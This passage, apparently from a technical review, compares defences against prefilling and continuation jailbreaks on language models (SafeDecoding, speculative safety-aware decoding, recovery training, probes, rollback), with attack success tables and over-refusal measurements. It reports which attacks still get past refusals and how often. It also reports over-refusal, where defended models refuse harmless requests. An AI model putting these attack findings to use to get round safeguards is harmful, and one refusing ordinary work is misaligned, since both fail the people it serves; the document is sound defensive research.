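Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, directly tested SafeDecoding against prefilling. For each of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions, they started each model's response with the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of the harmful answer that Qi and colleagues had paired with that instruction. The table gives the attack success rates, as judged by Qwen-max.

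| Model | Defence | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 33.0% | 34.2% | 34.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | SafeDecoding | 33.9% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 25.2% | 32.4% | 27.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | SafeDecoding | 25.2% | 30.6% | 30.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 68.2% | 68.8% | 65.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | SafeDecoding | 64.6% | 68.8% | 65.2% |

SafeDecoding had almost no effect. The largest change was for Vicuna with 10 prefilled tokens, where the attack succeeded on 12 fewer of the 330 instructions. Across all nine comparisons, the attack succeeded 1,287 times out of 2,970 without SafeDecoding and 1,275 times with it. The average harm scores also barely changed, and for both Llama models they were slightly higher with SafeDecoding at every prefill length.

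A faulty version of SafeDecoding probably doesn't explain the result, because the same version worked well against other attacks in the study. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of GCG from 86% to 0%, PAIR from 80% to 4% and DeepInception from 58% to 0%.

Wang and colleagues don't say where SafeDecoding's steering window began. They joined the harmful text to the instruction, which would have made it part of the input, so the software would most naturally have started counting at the first token the model generated. The small differences in success rates with and without SafeDecoding are weak evidence for this too. If the prefilled tokens had used up the window and the decoder was greedy, the answers would have been identical in both cases, and the success rates could have differed only if the judge model scored identical answers differently. Judge models can do this, so the results don't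 settle the question.

SafeDecoding did not protect the model in either case, but what we can learn from the experiment depends on where the window began. If it began after the prefilled text, SafeDecoding failed even though it could steer the model's next tokens. If it began at the start of the answer, no steering took place, and the result only confirms what the factorisation already implies.

The three models date from 2023, but newer models aren't necessarily more resistant. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, though only without SafeDecoding, and found attack success rates of 46.7% to 50.2%.

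### How quickly refusals disappear

A few prefilled tokens are often enough to make a model give a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues found that the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from near zero to 42.1% when they prefilled 5 tokens of a harmful answer, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

These rates are about 20 percentage points higher than those Wang and colleagues reported for the same model and data. The two studies used different judge models and may have differed in other settings. Comparisons within one study, such as SafeDecoding against no defence, are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

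In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer prefilled texts, taken from harmful answers that averaged over 3,500 tokens. They let the model continue each text and searched its next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. On AdvBench, 25 prefilled tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused fewer than 25% of requests with 100 prefilled tokens. With 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused no more than 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets.

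Zhang and colleagues measured these refusal rates by string matching, so the answers not counted as refusals may not all have been harmful. When Xue and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, string matching gave an attack success rate of 73.1%, while a judge model gave 22.9%. The refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of harm, but they are still useful for judging whether steering could work, because they show how rarely models start a refusal by themselves after harmful text. That determines how strongly a decoder would have to steer toward refusal.

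Zhang and colleagues also found that, as an answer from Llama 3.1 8B grew longer, the activations at its last token became harder to separate into harmful and harmless cases. The model computes its next logits from that position, so this may help explain why refusal words become unlikely. The researchers could still recover information about whether the text was harmful by other means, so the model had not lost it.

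*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports that all 50 open-weight models tested, from six providers, were vulnerable to prefilling. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers. Some hosted services have also offered prefilling, including Anthropic's interface for Claude in 2024, though some providers have since withdrawn it.

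### Attacks that encourage the model to continue

Prefilling is one of several attacks that exploit a model's tendency to continue a text. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) groups it with adversarial suffixes, the strings that GCG adds to a prompt. Qi and colleagues also connect the two, because GCG searches for text that makes a compliant opening more likely, which has much the same effect as prefilling one.

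Steering can change the start of the answer under GCG, where the model still writes it, but not under prefilling, where the attacker has already written it. This probably explains much of the contrast in Wang and colleagues' results, where SafeDecoding reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna to zero but left prefilling's at 65% to 69%.

Deng and colleagues studied how attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another, affected one continuation attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B. Disabling some heads, which they called safety heads, made the attack succeed more often, while disabling others, which they called continuation heads, made it succeed less often.

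Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. The attack succeeded against the unmodified Llama model on 58% of the 100 harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct. Amplifying three safety heads cut this to 16%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 92%. These results support the view that the model's tendency to continue competes with its tendency to refuse.

They used this competition to steer the logits. At each step, the decoder runs the model three times: unmodified, with the safety heads amplified and with the continuation heads amplified. If $z$, $z_s$ and $z_c$ are the resulting logits, it picks the token with the highest value of

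$$z + \alpha\,(z_s - z_c)$$

This is the DExperts formula, with two modified versions of the same model in place of the expert and anti-expert. The next table shows how often the continuation attack succeeded, as judged by GPT-4. The last column is a control in which the researchers steered with randomly chosen heads.

| Model and test set | No steering | Steering | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
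| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 26% | 11% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B, MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 10% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, JailbreakBench | 36% | 9% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaliciousInstruct | 68% | 7% | 67% |

Logit steering can therefore work against at least one continuation attack. The random heads had little effect, so the improvement depended on choosing the right heads and not only on the formula.

The decoder steered every token, so the experiment doesn't show that steering only the opening would work. The answers were limited to 32 tokens, which is too short to show whether harmful text would appear later. The researchers developed and tested the method on this one attack and left adversarial suffixes, role-play and attacks over several turns to future work.

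Steering the opening of an answer probably works better against other continuation attacks when the harmful text is in the user's message than when it is already in the answer. If it is in the message, the model still writes the first tokens of its answer, so steering may work, as it may against any other jailbreak. If it is already in the answer, the problem is the same as with prefilling. This follows from how the methods work, but the experiments with SafeDecoding and head-based steering didn't compare the two cases.

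### Answers that become harmful on their own

An answer can also turn harmful without prefilling. If steering covers only the first two tokens and the answer turns harmful at the fiftieth, the original model continues from the harmful text without steering, much as it would after prefilling.

The model reads only the text so far, so the prefilling results should be a reasonable guide to what happens next, though they may not be exact. A different model wrote the harmful answers in those experiments, and a model might respond differently to text in its own style.

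Xu and colleagues report answers in which the model refuses and then agrees, so an answer can change direction after the steering stops. Their results don't show how often a longer steering window would have prevented this. Secure speculative decoding held up against delayed attacks by correcting only the early positions, but in a quite different setting.

Random sampling can also produce the start of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by varying its sampling settings and succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions. Steering the opening makes a harmful start less likely, but it doesn't help the model recover from one.

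The risk also grows with the length of the answer if the model can't recover. Suppose each sentence has a 1% chance of turning a harmless answer harmful, and a harmful answer never turns back. After 20 sentences, 18% of answers would be harmful. If a harmful answer had a 50% chance of turning back at each new sentence, only about 2% would be harmful at any given point, although more would contain some harmful text.

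## Can steering later in the answer bring back a refusal?

Steering later in an answer can bring back a refusal, but only if the decoder uses predictions that favour stopping once harmful text has begun. An expert model trained on ordinary refusals usually doesn't provide such predictions. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to break off harmful answers and used it to steer larger ones, which cut the success rate of prefilling attacks to 15% or less. Other methods check the text as the model writes it, then stop the answer or go back and rewrite part of it. One of these, which detects harm rather than steering, worked even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

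### What the expert has to predict

Suppose a decoder applies SafeDecoding's formula at every token instead of only the first two. Partway through a harmful answer, the main model gives the start of a refusal a probability *r*, and the expert gives it *r′*. The combined value is *r* + α(*r′* − *r*). If *r* is close to zero, as it usually is at that point, this exceeds one half only when

$$r' > \frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

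SafeDecoding's threshold for the expert's refusal probability is 17% with α = 3 and 63% with α = 0.8. Steering for longer doesn't lower this threshold. If the expert also gives refusal almost no probability in the middle of harmful text, a greedy decoder can apply steering at 200 steps and continue the answer every time.

A model can reliably refuse under prompt attacks and still not meet the condition. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained models to keep refusing when an attack suppresses some of the internal activity that normally leads to refusal. They repeatedly found a pattern of activations that drove refusals, removed it, and trained the model to refuse without it. Afterwards, six kinds of prompt attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B only 0.5% of the time on average. But when they prefilled 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer, the same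 model gave a harmful answer 83.5% to 87.5% of the time.

The training did protect some other models against prefilling. On two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B, prefilling succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, and the average success rate across all five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefilled answers specifically. Their Llama model would make a poor expert for late steering, even though it resists prompt attacks very well.

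### Training a model to break off

Qi and colleagues trained for this directly, with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one consists of a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r* that begins immediately after them, even in the middle of a sentence. Training raises

$$p(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})$$

which is the probability of the refusal given the request and the harmful start. The result reads oddly, as when a numbered first step breaks off into "I cannot fulfill your request".

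They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples. Half the time, *k* was zero, which also trained the model to refuse immediately. Otherwise they drew *k* at random from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with the original model's answers, and gave these 80% of the weight.

After this training, prefilling succeeded on 2.8% of the HEx-PHI instructions with 5 harmful tokens and 4.5% with 40, compared with 42% to 57% before. The training also helped, though proportionally less, against attacks that let the model write the start of its answer. GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and that of an attack that varies the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

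Retraining, though distinct from logit steering, produces a model that gives refusal a high probability partway through harmful text. A steering decoder needs an expert that does this.

### A small expert that drafts and steers

Wang and colleagues used this training to build the expert for Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD). They retrained only TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and left the larger models unchanged. The expert and the larger model must share a vocabulary, but they don't have to come from the same family.

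TinyLlama can't simply replace SafeDecoding's expert, because it is much less capable than the models it has to steer. When the researchers tried this with Llama-2-13B, a steering strength high enough to resist prefilling severely damaged the model's ability to solve math problems. A lower strength preserved that ability but left the model vulnerable to prefilling. They needed a way to steer strongly only when the text was likely to be harmful.

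The solution builds on speculative decoding. A small model, TinyLlama, drafts three tokens, and the main model processes them in a single pass to get its probabilities at each position. The decoder combines the two models' probabilities using SafeDecoding's formula and picks a token. If this token matches the draft, the decoder moves on to the next drafted token. Otherwise, it keeps the new token, discards the rest of the draft and has TinyLlama draft again.

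The share of tokens that match the draft is also a warning signal. On a harmless request, the two models usually write similar continuations. After a harmful opening, TinyLlama tends to draft a refusal while the main model tends to continue, so fewer drafted tokens match. The decoder calculates this match ratio after every seven tokens and compares it with a threshold, initially 0.6. With seven tokens, at least five must match to exceed that initial threshold.

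A high ratio puts the decoder in its "intersection" mode, which protects the quality of ordinary answers. In this mode, the decoder considers tokens that both models rank highly, as SafeDecoding does, and steers gently, with α = 0.3 for the Llama 2 models. If none of the main model's top few choices is in the overlap, the decoder uses the main model's list of candidates instead. This prevents TinyLlama from blocking a good token because it gives that token a low probability.

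A low ratio switches the decoder to "union" mode, which considers the top ten tokens from each model and raises α to 0.8. (The published pseudocode reverses the comparison, but the paper's explanation and diagram are clear.) Unlike the overlap rule, the union always includes the expert's top choices, even if the main model ranks them very low.

The two modes can produce opposite results from the same predictions. Suppose the main model gives "the" a probability of 0.90 and "I", the start of a refusal, 0.0001, while TinyLlama gives them 0.05 and 0.90. With α = 0.3, "the" has a combined value of 0.65 and "I" has 0.27, so the harmful sentence continues. With α = 0.8, "the" falls to 0.22 and "I" rises to 0.72, so the refusal begins.

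The decoder starts in intersection mode and can't switch until it has written seven tokens, so a prefilled answer may continue for several words before strong steering begins. The switching threshold also falls by 0.1 after each check that leaves the mode unchanged, because the two models tend to agree more as an answer grows. If harm appears late in an answer that started well, the decoder may therefore need a larger disagreement between the models to switch. The prefilling tests put the harmful text at the very start, so they don't measure how often this happens.

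### How well the small expert works

The table gives the success rates of attacks that prefill the answer with 10, 20 or 40 harmful tokens on the HEx-PHI instructions. "Retrained" means Wang and colleagues applied the recovery training to the main model.

| Model | Defence | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Retrained | 1.2% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | SSD | 3.6% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
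| Llama-2-13B | SSD | 3.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | Retrained | 20.6% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | SSD | 10.9% | 10.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrained | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SSD | 2.5% | 5.9% | 4.7% |

Without a defence, prefilling had succeeded 25% to 69% of the time on these models, and SafeDecoding had barely helped where it was tested. SSD's results are therefore strong evidence that logit steering can work after a harmful opening, provided the expert has learned to switch to a refusal at that point. The result doesn't depend on TinyLlama, because the expert for Llama 3.1 was a retrained one-billion-parameter model from the newer Llama 3.2 family.

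On Vicuna, SSD did better than retraining the model itself, perhaps partly because of the steering strength. The researchers used α = 2 for Vicuna in union mode because Vicuna resisted attacks less well than Llama 2. At that strength, the expert has to give refusal a probability of only about 25% for the combined value to exceed one half, so the steered model can return to refusing even when the expert alone probably wouldn't.

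On the Llama models, retraining usually worked better than SSD. Even where the success rates were close, the retrained model's answers were less harmful. With 40 prefilled tokens on Llama-2-7B, the average harm score was 1.54 after retraining and 1.85 with SSD, on a scale of 1 to 5. Small differences in success rates are weak evidence, because the paper reports SSD's result for 20 tokens at the same default settings as both 5.8% and 4.5%.

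SSD's success rates on both Llama 2 models rose steadily as the prefilled text grew from 10 to 40 tokens. The researchers didn't test longer prefilled texts, and the expert's training had included harmful starts of at most 100 tokens.

Stronger steering in intersection mode can also weaken the defence. Raising α in that mode from 0.3 to 0.6 increased the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-2-7B to 8.2%. The researchers suggest that stronger steering brings the combined predictions closer to TinyLlama's, which raises the match ratio and makes the decoder less likely to switch to union mode, where it would steer more strongly.

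SSD protected against prefilling, but it was weaker than SafeDecoding against other attacks on Vicuna. With SSD, PAIR succeeded 18% of the time, GCG 10% and DeepInception 8%, while SafeDecoding held all three to 4% or less. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's. The warning signal could also fail if an attack made both models comply, since they would then agree on harmful tokens. The attacks in these tests were not designed to exploit this weakness.

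A decoder can also compute a steering signal for every token without a trained expert model. In *The Geometry of Refusal*, Ratnakar and Vats (2026) steered with the difference between the logits under a restrictive system prompt and those under an unrestricted one. They report that attack success on Llama-3.3-70B fell from 68.8% to 9.4%, but they seem to have forced only the first word of the answer and did not measure over-refusal.

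### Returning the model to the start of a turn

A defender can put the model back in a position where it already tends to refuse, instead of making a refusal more likely in the middle of a sentence. Chat software marks each turn in a conversation with special tokens, and a short sequence of them comes just before the assistant's answer. Safety training has repeatedly paired this sequence with refusals. Any-Depth Alignment, the method of Zhang and colleagues, inserts this sequence again partway through the answer.

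One version, called Rethinking, needs no training. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software copies the text so far, adds the tokens that start an assistant turn, and has the model write a trial answer of up to 20 tokens. If the trial answer contains a refusal, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

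The other version uses the model's hidden states. The software inserts the same tokens, runs the model once, and passes the hidden state at one of those tokens to a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum. If the probe indicates harm, the software stops the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe for each model on about 600,000 positions from harmful and harmless answers. In the models they tested, probes at the inserted tokens reached more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out examples and consistently did better than probes at the last ordinary token of the answer.

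To look for an explanation, the researchers tracked several internal features associated with refusal in Gemma 2 on one harmful prompt. These features were almost inactive while the model processed the harmful answer, then became active at the inserted tokens. A single prompt can't establish how the method works in general, but the pattern fits the idea that the model still represents the harm internally and that the start of a turn lets this information influence what it writes next.

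The main test used Gemma-2-9B with 500 tokens of harmful text already in the answer. The table gives the share of cases in which each method refused or flagged the answer. "Asking the model" means prompting it to judge whether its previous response was harmful. Granite Guardian is a separate IBM model that classifies text.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
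| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Trial answer | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Asking the model | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Granite Guardian | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Recovery training uses harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, yet the retrained model still returned to refusing about half the time after openings of 500 tokens. But an attacker could try again with a longer opening or a different request, so this isn't a dependable defence.

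The scoring somewhat disadvantages recovery training in this comparison. The retrained model had to produce a recognised refusal phrase within its next 50 tokens, so a later or differently worded refusal counted as a failure. The probe and Granite Guardian only had to flag the text, and classifying 500 tokens of harmful text is usually easier than writing a refusal in the middle of it.

The probe's near-perfect results may also be slightly optimistic. Its harmful training examples and the prefilled text in the test both came from a jailbroken GPT model, so the probe could have learned something about that model's style. It can't have relied on this alone, because in a separate test, where prompt attacks led Gemma to write harmful answers itself, the probe cut the attacks' average success rate from over 50% to 2%. Recovery training helped much less in that test. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the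 time against the retrained Gemma and 92% against the original.

The trial answer works only as well as the model's ordinary refusals. It restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 harmful tokens but did worse on a DeepSeek reasoning model with weaker safety training, where the probe remained close to 100%. Asking Gemma about its previous answer was more reliable than the trial answer on all four test sets, but this approach was ineffective for reasoning models, which need to write at length before they reach a judgement.

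Zhang and colleagues also tested how well each defence survived further training on harmless instructions. With 100 prefilled tokens, the retrained Gemma's refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% after only 50 steps. The probe still caught more than 99% of cases after 1,000 steps. SSD might have a similar advantage, because its ability to return to a refusal comes from a separate expert, which training the main model wouldn't change. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and if the main model changed too much, it could stop matching the expert on harmless requests.

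### Detecting and stopping instead of steering

Any-Depth Alignment doesn't change the scores from which the main answer comes. Until a check stops the answer, every token follows the model's original distribution:

$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The inserted tokens affect only a temporary branch, so they don't change the text the user receives. If the check finds harm, the software ends the answer. The method is therefore closer to an output filter than to logit steering, even though it runs during generation and uses the model's own predictions.

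The safety of steering depends mainly on how much probability refusal receives at each step, while the safety of detection depends mainly on how often a check misses harm and how much text the user can read before the next check. If checks come every 100 tokens and harm is equally likely to begin anywhere between them, the model writes about 50 harmful tokens on average before a check can catch it. A streaming service would already have shown these to the user, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful tokens may get through.

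A method can also read next-token probabilities without steering them. At a random fifth of the positions in an answer, Zhao and colleagues add the start of a disclaimer to a temporary copy of the text. A lightly tuned copy of the model then computes the probability that the disclaimer continues with "illegal and unethical". If that probability is high enough, the software stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. The disclaimer never enters the real answer, and the original model's scores stay the same.

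Across seven prompt attacks, this method reduced average attack success to 4.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.8% on Mistral-7B, far below SafeDecoding's rates in the same tests. The main results don't cover prefilling, but they make it plausible that a model can still produce a usable warning signal while continuing a harmful answer. The signal was strongest immediately after the harmful text and weakened with delay, so checking only the finished answer worked less well.

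### Going back before continuing

A detector can also decide when to steer. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, to check the answer every 20 tokens. A buffer keeps the latest 40 tokens hidden from the user. If the guard model finds harm, the software deletes the buffered tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and generates that part again with some form of intervention. It can make up to five attempts.

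One intervention was contrastive logit steering, which works like ROSE but subtracts the logits of an uncensored version of the model with a harmful system prompt. On BeaverTails, a set of safety test prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses 12.28% of the time without intervention. Steering every token at full strength reduced this to 6.55% but destroyed answer quality. Steering only after a rollback reduced it to 4.57% and kept the answers usable. As with ROSE, subtraction at full strength cancels matching logits, so it does much less damage when the decoder applies it only to passages that have failed a check.

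Rollback alone accounted for little of the improvement. When the software deleted the unsafe tokens and sampled new ones without steering, the harmful response rate was still 10.06%. We would expect this if the earlier text usually leads the model back to the same kind of answer.

Hu and colleagues also put an apology where the deleted passage had begun and let the model continue normally. This reduced the rate to 6.09%, so a refusal opening can change what follows even in the middle of an answer. The rate fell further, to 4.53%, when the model wrote a short criticism of its previous text, beginning with the same apology.

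The researchers didn't test whether rollback would stop prefilling. Rollback deletes only tokens that the model has written. If an attacker has supplied the first 100 tokens, rollback returns the model to the end of that text, where it is just as likely to continue as before. The intervention then has to start a refusal there, as SSD does. A service could also delete the attacker's text, but it would have to recognise that the text was harmful and not just an unusual way of setting the answer's format.

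Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained the model itself to go back and replace harmful passages. When it recognises one, it writes a special "backtrack" token, repeats the passage, and then writes a "replace" token followed by a safer version. It can then continue the answer. This suits a long, useful answer with one offensive sentence, where a full refusal would discard the useful parts too. Gemma 2 27B generated the training data by writing answers with harmful passages and a correction for each.

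When 100 answers were prefilled with helpful text followed by the beginning of a harmful passage, Gemma-2-9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases. Backtracking reduced this to 9%, while a related method, in which a trained token makes the model discard the whole answer and start again, reduced it only to 45%. The test examples closely resembled the training data, which probably favoured backtracking. But backtracking also reduced the rate on the harmful HEx-PHI answers, from 61.0% to 5.7%.

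Backtrack tokens also give logit steering a clear target at any point in an answer because, like the refusal tokens of Jain and colleagues, they have a single meaning. Sel and colleagues propose using a separate token for each safety policy and applying a logit bias to make each kind of correction more or less frequent.

They don't report a test of this bias, and applying it at every token could cause many unnecessary corrections. Suppose the token has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing at each position in a harmless answer. Over 500 tokens, the chance of an unnecessary correction is about 0.5%. A bias of 5 would raise it to about 52%. An unnecessary correction may do less damage than an unnecessary refusal, since the model can replace one harmless sentence with another and continue its answer.

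## What does steering cost in fluency, helpfulness and speed?

Steering the first few tokens has little effect on fluency or speed. Its main drawback is over-refusal, though estimates of the increase vary widely. In two studies of SafeDecoding, the share of harmless but sensitive requests that the model failed to answer rose by 8 to 54 percentage points. Steering a whole answer can do more damage, because small changes add up over hundreds of tokens. Most methods therefore steer only the opening, which leaves the model exposed to prefilling, or steer strongly only when an answer looks risky.

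### How small biases add up

Suppose that at each token of a harmless answer, the model has a 0.001% chance of breaking off into a refusal. A bias of 5 multiplies the odds by 148, which raises the chance to about 0.15%. At a single token, this is negligible. If the decoder keeps the bias on for 200 tokens, the chance of at least one interruption is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00148)^{200} \approx 0.26$$

The decoder would interrupt about a quarter of harmless answers, compared with 0.2% without the bias. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the share would be 77%. With a steering window of two tokens, it would be 0.3%.

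This example assumes that the decoder samples and that the chance is the same at every token. A greedy decoder would never pick a token with a probability of 0.15%. In real text, the probabilities vary, which can make a fixed bias more harmful because refusal words also have ordinary uses. If "cannot" has a 1% chance of coming next in a recipe, as in a warning about freezing the dough, the same bias raises that chance to 60%. The decoder would then distort the answer without making it a refusal.

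A weaker bias would avoid most of this damage but offer little protection. The bias in the first example would have to be about 1.6 or lower to interrupt no more than 1% of 200-token answers. At the start of an answer to a harmful request, a bias of 1.6 raises a 2% chance of refusal to only about 9%, while a bias of 5 raises it to 75%.

Developers can avoid this trade-off by steering strongly for only a few tokens, as SafeDecoding does. They can also wait for a sign of risk before steering strongly. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) uses disagreement between the large model and its small expert as that sign. If a risk signal wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers and the decoder applied the bias of 5 only to those, it would interrupt about 0.5% of harmless answers instead of 26%.

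Both solutions weaken the defence. A two-token window offers almost no protection against prefilling, and a risk signal can start strong steering later in the answer only if the attack triggers it.

### Fluency and helpfulness

Steering can affect fluency without affecting helpfulness, or the reverse. For example, a polite refusal to give a cake recipe is fluent but unhelpful. Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency, would not reveal this problem, because refusals consist of common phrases that a language model predicts easily.

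Perplexity also changes little when steering alters only the opening of a long answer, because it is the exponential of the negative log-probability averaged over all tokens. If steering replaced the first two tokens of a 200-token answer with tokens 148 times less likely, and the rest stayed equally predictable, perplexity would rise by about 5%. Making every token 1.65 times less likely would raise it by 65%.

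Direct evidence on perplexity is scarce for methods that steer toward refusal. The closest recent evidence comes from *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which describes a method that steers a model's internal activations at a randomly chosen share of token positions. When the researchers used it to make Gemma 2-2B less toxic, perplexity and the repetition of short phrases both rose steadily with the share of positions steered. Steering every position was among the worst settings on both measures, but steering fewer positions usually required stronger steering at each one. A logit bias might affect fluency differently, but the result supports the idea that steering more positions reduces fluency more.

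Just-Eval uses a judge model to rate answers from 1 to 5 on separate qualities, including helpfulness, depth and clarity, the closest of its ratings to fluency. Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on 800 of its instructions. The method lowered Vicuna's helpfulness from 4.25 to 4.07 and its depth from 3.92 to 3.71, while clarity rose slightly, from 4.78 to 4.84. The expert model alone scored 4.23 for clarity but only 2.61 for helpfulness, because its answers were readable but it refused many harmless requests.

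Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 1,000 Just-Eval instructions. SafeDecoding lowered helpfulness by 0.17 to 0.28 points on three models but never lowered clarity by more than 0.05. SSD lowered helpfulness by only 0.04 to 0.14 points on the same models, but by 0.30 points on the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

Judge models can also respond to an answer's tone. When Wang and colleagues retrained Vicuna to resist prefilling, its rating for being engaging rose from 3.93 to 4.36. They traced this mainly to the harmless examples in the training data, which taught the model to begin with phrases such as "Of course! I'm happy to help". Most of the increase remained when they limited answers to about the original length. An apologetic opening might similarly lower a rating even when the rest of the answer is unchanged, so some of the measured drop in ratings from steering toward refusal could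 be due to tone.

### Ordinary tasks and mathematics

SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score by only 0.07 points out of 10. Llama 2's score fell more, from 6.38 to 6.07, or about 5%. This may be because Llama 2 already tends to refuse more, so refusal words are more likely to be among the candidates for the next word when it answers a harmless request. Some other defences lowered Llama 2's score much further. Adding an example of a refusal to the prompt cut it to 3.96, and having the model check its own answers for harm cut it to 1.31.

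MT-Bench averages scores across eight kinds of task, including writing, coding and mathematics, so a small overall loss can result from a larger loss in one of them. Vicuna's overall loss of 0.07 points could come from a loss of 0.56 points in mathematics and none elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues tested mathematics separately with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table gives the scores out of 100. "Retrained" is the main model after it was trained to break off harmful answers.

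| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3 | 31.5 | 26.5 | Not tested |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.6 | 15.5 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8 | Not tested | 75.2 | 10.3 |

SafeDecoding lowered the Llama 2 models' math scores by about one point each, but Vicuna lost more than a third of its score. Vicuna's drop is surprising because the method steers only the first two tokens. A different opening may have led Vicuna to skip its working or answer more cautiously, but the scores alone can't show this. Vicuna's small loss on MT-Bench is therefore not good evidence that its mathematical ability was intact.

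Part of Vicuna's drop could reflect a change in wording, depending on how Wang and colleagues scored the answers. They say they used ROUGE-1, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference solution. A correct solution in different words can therefore lose points, and a solution with one wrong number can score almost full marks. But the scores look more like ordinary accuracy. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8, close to the 86.9% that Dang and colleagues found by checking only the final answer. The description of the scoring may be wrong, in which case the losses would be real errors in mathematics.

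SSD lowered scores more consistently, by between 8% and 18%. It steers every token of a harmless answer, though gently, using an expert much worse at mathematics than the main model. This probably explains why SSD lowered the scores of both Llama 2 models more than SafeDecoding did.

Even so, SSD did much less damage than retraining the main model, which cut Llama 3.1's mathematics score from 81.8 to 10.3 and its helpfulness from 4.23 to 3.44. Retraining with other data or settings might preserve more ability. One advantage of keeping the safety training in a separate expert is that the decoder can give that expert little weight when a request seems harmless.

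### When contrast runs through the whole answer

ROSE steers every token, so it can affect the whole answer. Dang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the defended model's answers with the undefended model's, and a win rate of 50% means the two are equally good. The defended models' win rates were 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% for Gemma 2 9B.

Over-refusal can't explain why the judge almost always preferred the undefended model on ordinary instructions. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, ROSE raised the share of requests without a substantive answer from 7.2% to 10.4% for Llama and from 16.8% to 17.2% for Gemma, and left it at 4.0% for Qwen.

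Self-CD, a related method that contrasts the model's predictions with and without an emphasis on safety in the prompt, did equally badly, winning between 1.0% and 2.3% of comparisons. The other methods, which change internal activations instead of contrasting logits, won between 38% and 52%. This suggests a problem with contrasting logits throughout an answer, or with how the researchers set up these two methods.

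The second possibility deserves some weight, because Zhong and colleagues, who developed ROSE, had found a gain of about 6 points on AlpacaEval using greedy decoding with older models. ROSE makes sampled text more random, which could account for part of the disagreement if the later test used sampling. But in tests by Hu and colleagues, a similar contrast applied at full strength to every token also ruined answers, so the method itself is probably part of the problem, and a developer can't assume that an answer is good just because it isn't a refusal.

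### Harmless requests that look harmful

General tests such as MT-Bench contain few harmless requests that a model might refuse because they sound dangerous. XSTest is made up of such requests, like how to kill a computer process. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on it, counting refusals with both a judge model and string matching.

| Defence | Refusals according to the judge | Answers with a refusal phrase |
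|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| SSD | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| Retrained main model | 29.6% | 49.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4% | 65.6% |

SSD added almost no refusals, probably because it steers gently when the two models agree. SafeDecoding raised the refusal rate by 8.4 percentage points according to the judge, or 21 more refusals for 250 requests. The increase was 38.8 points, or 97 more answers, under string matching, which counts any answer containing a refusal phrase.

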